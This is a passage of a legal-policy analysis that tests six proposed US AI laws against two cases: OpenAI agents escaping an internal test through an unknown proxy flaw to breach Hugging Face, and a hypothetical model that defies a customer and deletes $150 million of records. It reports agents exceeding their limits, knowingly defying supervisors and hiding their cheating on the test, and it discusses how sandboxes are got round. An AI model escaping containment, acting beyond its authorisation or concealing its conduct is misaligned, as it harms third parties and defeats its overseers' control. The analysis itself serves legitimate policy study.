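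| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | Congress, through the statute; later a new department | Pause: systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Ban: superintelligence | Pause: enactment. Ban: the system meets the definition | Training and release; for superintelligence, every stage | Pause: until the department is ready. Ban: permanent | No procedure in the sponsors' summaries | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

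The entries for the model act are based on the accounts by Zvi, Chilson and Green-Lowe, and those for the ban on its sponsors' summaries and press reports.

Two cases show how these terms work together. Case A is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. In Case B, which is hypothetical, a company sells a hosted model that manages other firms' business software. The model ignores a customer's instructions and deletes that customer's records, causing $150 million in damage and no deaths.

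Both cases assume that the law had already taken effect, that officials had written the necessary rules, and that the models exceeded the law's threshold. No court has interpreted any of these texts, so every result below is an interpretation of the wording.

### Case A under the AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI had made its models less likely to refuse cyberattack requests so that it could measure the most they could do in an attack, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reported that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal package proxy, a server that supplies software to other machines. They accessed a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found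 no evidence that they had altered its public models or datasets, or the software it supplies to others.

OpenAI would fall under the bill because of its revenue from earlier models, and its unreleased model probably would too.

The agents' conduct resembles two of the bill's four kinds of incident. They attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack and, as Axios reported, acknowledged to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked. They also tried to hide their cheating, which may count as concealment from a monitoring mechanism. But the bill covers all four kinds only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and these agents were taking a test.

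HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the episode "would fall outside the law entirely" because it happened within a deliberate evaluation. The bill's wording supports this conclusion more than it first appears to. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives says red-teaming must be adversarial, realistic and in a controlled environment, so "other structured testing" must mean tests that lack at least one of those features. The exercise may have stopped being red-teaming when the agents left the sandbox, but OpenAI could argue that it was still a structured test because its researchers had started the run, the agents were still working on the assigned problem, and nobody had ended it.

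The argument against applying the exclusion starts with the word "structured", which implies that someone has set limits. The agents had broken through those limits, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The exclusion also applies to the trigger for ten or more deaths. If it excluded everything agents did after escaping from a test, agents that escaped and shut down a hospital, killing a hundred patients, would not have caused a covered incident. A court would look for a way to avoid that result.

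The sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill, but that is weak evidence of what the exclusion means, because the draft predates the disclosure.

The better reading is that the exclusion covers what the agents did inside the sandbox but not what they did on the open internet. It could plausibly be read to cover both, though, and a company facing fines of up to $20 million a day would argue that it does. Congress could settle the question by adding that the exclusion ends once a model acts on a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

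Even if the bill applied, an order would have come too late to stop the attack. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, so its incident report would have been due on 4 August, 22 days after the attack ended. According to HotHardware, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself. The secretary could still have ordered OpenAI to stop running the unreleased model until it repaired its test environment.

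### Case A under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exclusion for tests. The U.S. House text lets the secretary of commerce restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, and running a model through the company's own evaluation is internal use in any ordinary sense. OpenAI could object that a model counts as a frontier model only if someone makes it available or uses it in commerce. But the power over internal use would mean very little if it did not apply to a company's own work with an unreleased model.

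The bill also covers the kind of conduct the agents engaged in, an unsupervised cyberattack outside their developer's control. But the secretary would have to find a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Access to some datasets and credentials falls far short of that, so the secretary would have to base the finding on what the same models might do next.

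There is a serious argument that the agents might do much worse. They had exploited a previously unknown software flaw without human help, and many other companies download models and code from Hugging Face. If agents used stolen credentials to plant malicious code there, they might damage thousands of companies at once.

On the other hand, the agents were looking for answers to a test, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review, and apparently changed nothing that Hugging Face distributes. OpenAI acted to contain them the day it identified them. A risk that the developer has contained is hard to describe as "present or impending", and the secretary must lift an order once the imminent risk has passed.

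A provisional order on 20 July would probably have been lawful, because it needs only a preliminary determination. A final order would have been much harder to justify unless OpenAI had wanted to repeat the test with the same safeguards. The secretary could also have issued a narrower order allowing OpenAI to run cyber tests on these models only on machines with no route to the internet.

The bill's reporting rules fit the breach better than its emergency power does. Developers need not report deceptive behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but the bill has no such exception for loss of control. OpenAI would therefore have had 72 hours, until about 23 July, to report the breach. The under secretary for AI security could then have required a licensed assessor to re-examine OpenAI's safeguards, and would not have needed to find a catastrophic risk first. That might have been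 the bill's most useful response to an incident that did limited damage.

### Case A under the other four designs

S. 5616 would not have let the Commerce Department stop the test. The bill defines deployment as an action by the developer to release a model or provide access to it, so a model that escapes has not been deployed. The department could fine OpenAI up to $1 million a day if the test broke federal standards for red-teaming or cybersecurity. If OpenAI later wanted to release the new model, the department could demand records of the breach and prohibit the release because of the cyber risk. It could not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, the older of the two models, which OpenAI had already begun to release.

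S. 2938 describes the breach almost exactly. It counts a system as out of control if the system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", with no exception for tests. But the definition only sets out what the energy department should look for. If OpenAI was taking part in the programme, the department could examine both models and warn Congress, but OpenAI could carry on.

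The 2024 model act would probably have let the government stop the models. A president could plausibly have called an autonomous attack by more than a thousand agents a national security risk, then suspended OpenAI's permits or halted the whole frontier industry. The permit system might also have helped earlier, because the judges would have considered OpenAI's protection against escape before the company trained the model. They could not have checked for a flaw that nobody knew about, but they could have required a test network with no outside connection.

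The Sanders–Casar bill relies most heavily on the breach, but whether it would have prevented the breach depends on when the pause began. If the pause had begun before OpenAI trained the unreleased model, the model would not exist. If it had begun afterwards, the reported terms would have stopped OpenAI from releasing or modifying the model but might not have stopped the internal test that caused the breach.

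The new department would later supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks", according to the summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. To check that a developer had removed such a capability, the department would need to test the model with its refusals weakened, much as OpenAI did, so a ban on dangerous capabilities would still require secure test environments.

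### Case B: $150 million of damage and no deaths

The AI Kill Switch Act fits this case best. Either deaths or economic damage can trigger the bill. Nobody died, but the $150 million loss exceeds the $100 million threshold. The testing exclusion does not apply because the customer was using the model for ordinary business.

The bill does not define economic damage, and the first estimates might fall below $100 million. Low estimates would probably not prevent an order, because a model that disobeys its operator in this way may also meet the loss-of-control trigger, which has no minimum for damage. The secretary of homeland security could then order a full shutdown, or just suspend the model's access to customers' records.

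Published descriptions of this power differ on when it begins. Politico (2026) described authority over models "the government deems too dangerous", and the sponsors' announcement, from Ted Lieu's office, similarly refers to a system "that can cause catastrophic harm". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) instead described orders "after catastrophic incidents".

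If researchers had shown the secretary a week before the deletion that the model tended to ignore such instructions in tests, the secretary would still have had to wait, because the text requires a finding that an incident "has occurred". Under Politico's description, the secretary could have acted immediately. TechRepublic was right about the timing but made the trigger sound narrower than it is. A $150 million loss is serious, but it is less than a sixth of the amount that counts as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act.

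Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could not rely on the damage already done. Some of it might not count, because the bill covers only property damage or loss. Deleted records probably qualify, since the definition includes intangible property, but lost sales may not. The secretary would need evidence that the same fault could soon cause a far larger loss. If the model worked for seven similar customers and could delete all their records at once, the total would be about $1.05 billion. The company would argue that these were seven incidents, and the bill does not define when linked failures count as one. If the same faulty update caused them all on the same day, it seems reasonable to count them as one incident.

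The other designs would be of little use after a loss of this kind. S. 5616 includes no power to withdraw a released model, and its tests do not cover loss of control. Under S. 2938, the energy department could only study the fault. The model act's emergency powers apply only when there is a national security risk, which one firm's lost records would not normally create.

The Sanders–Casar pause would apparently leave the model on sale and might delay its repair, because the developer could not retrain it until the pause ended. Removing dangerous capabilities would not help much either, because the model needs to be able to delete records to do its job. The fault was using that ability against instructions.

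### Harm that has happened and harm that might

Of the two House bills, the Kill Switch Act deals well with a moderate loss that has already occurred, but it does not let the secretary prevent the first such loss. The FRONTIER Act allows prevention, but only when the feared event is enormous.

Evidence of a past event is usually easier to check than a prediction. Investigators can examine logs, interview customers and add up losses, and a judge can follow what they did. A prediction about a model's next attack depends on contested tests and on assumptions about how people will use the model, which gives an official more room to exaggerate. This difference supports the two bills' use of a low threshold for past harm and a stricter one for predicted harm.

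It does not support waiting when the first incident could kill thousands of people. A trigger based on past harm is nearly useless for biological weapons, but it may be adequate for faulty business software, since companies can restore records and courts can award damages.

The FRONTIER Act's threshold also measures the wrong thing in some cases. It depends on how much damage an incident could do, with only a vague requirement that the risk be "material". If an official considered a 1% chance material, a model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage could qualify, although the expected loss is only $20 million, while a model certain to cause $900 million in damage would not. Giving extreme events some priority makes sense because society recovers from them less easily, but a rule that leaves officials powerless against the second model is hard to defend.

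Passing both bills would not fill this gap either. If officials had strong evidence that a model would cause $300 million in damage next week, neither secretary could act, because one needs an incident to have occurred and the other needs a larger risk. Congress could set a lower threshold for orders lasting a few days and require the $1 billion finding for longer ones.

### Speed against review

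In Case A, a faster legal procedure would not have helped, because OpenAI identified its agents only after the attack had ended. Better monitoring inside the company might have helped, along with a duty to tell the government and the victim as soon as agents leave a test environment. Under both House bills, the reporting period starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report later.

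Case B is different because everyone knows whose model it is, and the model may still be working for other customers, so an order within hours could prevent a second loss. But a mistaken order could be expensive. If the model earns its developer $5 million a day, a 45-day provisional suspension under the FRONTIER Act would cost the developer $225 million in revenue, more than the damage that prompted it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer could ask the D.C. Circuit on the first day to suspend a shutdown. If the court refused and later upheld the order, the shutdown could last indefinitely.

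Customers would lose service as well. TechRepublic noted that firms relying on hosted models for essential work would face a new risk of losing access under a federal order. The Kill Switch Act lets only the developer ask for reconsideration or go to the D.C. Circuit. The FRONTIER Act reserves the hearing for the developer, though its court provisions do not expressly limit who may sue. A hospital that depends on the model might have a stronger reason to object than the developer does, but neither bill gives it a clear way to be heard in the first days.

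### Partial orders and blanket bans

A partial order would be enough in Case B if engineers could quickly identify the fault. The model could keep answering questions and drafting schedules while a person approved every deletion. An order under either House bill could require this, but under S. 5616 the under secretary could only prohibit a release or allow it.

Case A shows why a partial order might fail. The sandbox was a partial restriction, and the agents got round it through a flaw nobody had noticed. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of actions once they had internet access. Officials should be less confident in a restriction that depends on software when the model is very good at finding software flaws. Physically disconnecting the test machines, or not running the model at all, would be safer.

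That is a reasonable argument for completely halting a particular model. It gives less support to the Sanders–Casar pause, which would treat a translation model the same as a similarly sized model that had attacked another company. The pause has one advantage in that officials would not need to find the dangerous model first, but it would mostly burden developers whose models had caused no harm.

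### Weights already published or copied abroad

As far as anyone has reported, the weights of the models in both cases stayed with their developers. In an interview published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), Lieu argued that the Kill Switch Act should pass because "advanced closed-weight models" were already breaking into other companies.

If the developer in Case B had instead published the weights a month earlier, the secretary of homeland security could order it to stop its own service and could send separate orders to any cloud companies that met the revenue test. Thousands of others might still be running copies on their own machines. They would have no duties under the bill, and nobody would know who many of them were.

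An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover modified versions of the suspended model, but would bind only the developer and people connected with it. It would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the weights in Brazil and retrained them, even though it covered the retrained model.

Asking websites to remove the files would make the model harder for casual users to find, but a determined user needs only one copy. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte. A user with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download that in a little over two hours, so a removal order issued the next day would come too late to keep them from getting a copy.

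The government can do far more before publication. S. 5616 and S. 2938 define deployment to include open-source release, so before publishing, a developer would have to complete the Commerce Department's test under S. 5616 or join the Energy Department's programme under S. 2938. The under secretary could also prohibit publication under S. 5616. The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a substantial modification that requires a new risk report, but lets the developer publish the report and the weights simultaneously. The Commerce Department might therefore learn of the danger just as the downloads began. Requiring the report 30 days earlier would give the secretary time to act.

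Stolen weights raise the same problem, and the thief will also ignore American orders. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports must cover unauthorised access to weights, which might help investigators find a copy before it spreads. If the copy reached a server in an uncooperative country, none of the six designs would give an official a reliable way to delete it. The government would be left with diplomacy, sanctions, criminal charges and perhaps a cyber operation.

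Officials would have more influence over the computers needed to run the copy. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, and many more to run a thousand agents at once. S. 5616's checks on the foreign customers of chip sellers and cloud companies might expose a group trying to run a stolen model on a large scale. The checks would not stop a group that already had the chips, and two ordinary eight-chip servers could run one copy.
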